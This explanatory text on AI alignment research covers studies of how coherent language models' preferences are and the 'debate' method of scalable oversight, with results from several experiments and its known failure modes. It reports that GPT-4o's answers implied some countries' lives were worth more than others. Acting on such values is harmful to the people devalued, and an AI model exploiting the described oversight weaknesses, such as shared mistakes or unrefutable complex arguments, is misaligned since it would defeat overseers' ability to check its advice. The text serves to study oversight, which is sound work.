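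Both results can be right, because the studies measured different kinds of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues compared answers to different questions and allowed for randomness in each, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much repeated answers to one question varied. Suppose a model prefers A to B in 80% of attempts, B to C in 80%, and A to C in 95%. These frequencies fit a single scale almost perfectly, with A at the top. Yet someone who asks each question only once will get circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 7% of the time. The tasks also differed in length. Choosing between two short descriptions takes one step, and Hägele and colleagues found the most randomness in long tasks.

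Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose one of the two outcomes, so some apparent preferences may be close to indifference. In another study from 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values changed a great deal with the question's format. A stated preference also doesn't show how a model would act.

Even if larger models have more coherent preferences, those preferences are not necessarily better. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, and these values fitted the scale as well as any others. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this.

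### Two advocates and a weaker judge

Consistency checks can show that a more capable system has contradicted itself, but anyone acting on its advice also needs to know whether the advice is good. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which answer is right.

Suppose a judge must decide the total of a bill with 1,024 items but has time to check only one. Two accountants who have read the whole bill give different totals. Each then states a subtotal for the first half and one for the second. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge asks them to split that half and give subtotals again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single item, and the judge looks it up. An honest accountant can always win, even though the judge doesn't have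 time to add up the bill herself.

Most real disputes don't divide so neatly, so researchers have tested debate with questions whose answers they already knew. Often the debaters have read a long story that the judge hasn't. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that human judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

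Debate doesn't always help. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people who could look at the text for a limited time were no more accurate with a short debate than without one. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones on subjects including mathematics and programming. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had read something the judges had not. When both had the same material and the judges were just less able, the results were mixed. Debate seems to be better at passing on information than at making up for weaker reasoning.

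The judge's existing opinions also affect how much an AI debate helps. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that people assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI system, but those who started with mainstream views gained more than sceptics did.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that when one AI system oversees another rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability, oversight succeeds 52% of the time with debate and between 9% and 14% of the time with three other methods. The estimated success rates fell further as the gap in ability grew.

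A debate can also fail when both debaters share a mistake, since neither will point it out. It can also fail when an argument is so complicated that the honest debater knows it must be wrong but can't find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules under which a debater should gain nothing from such an argument. Their proof assumes that the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability.
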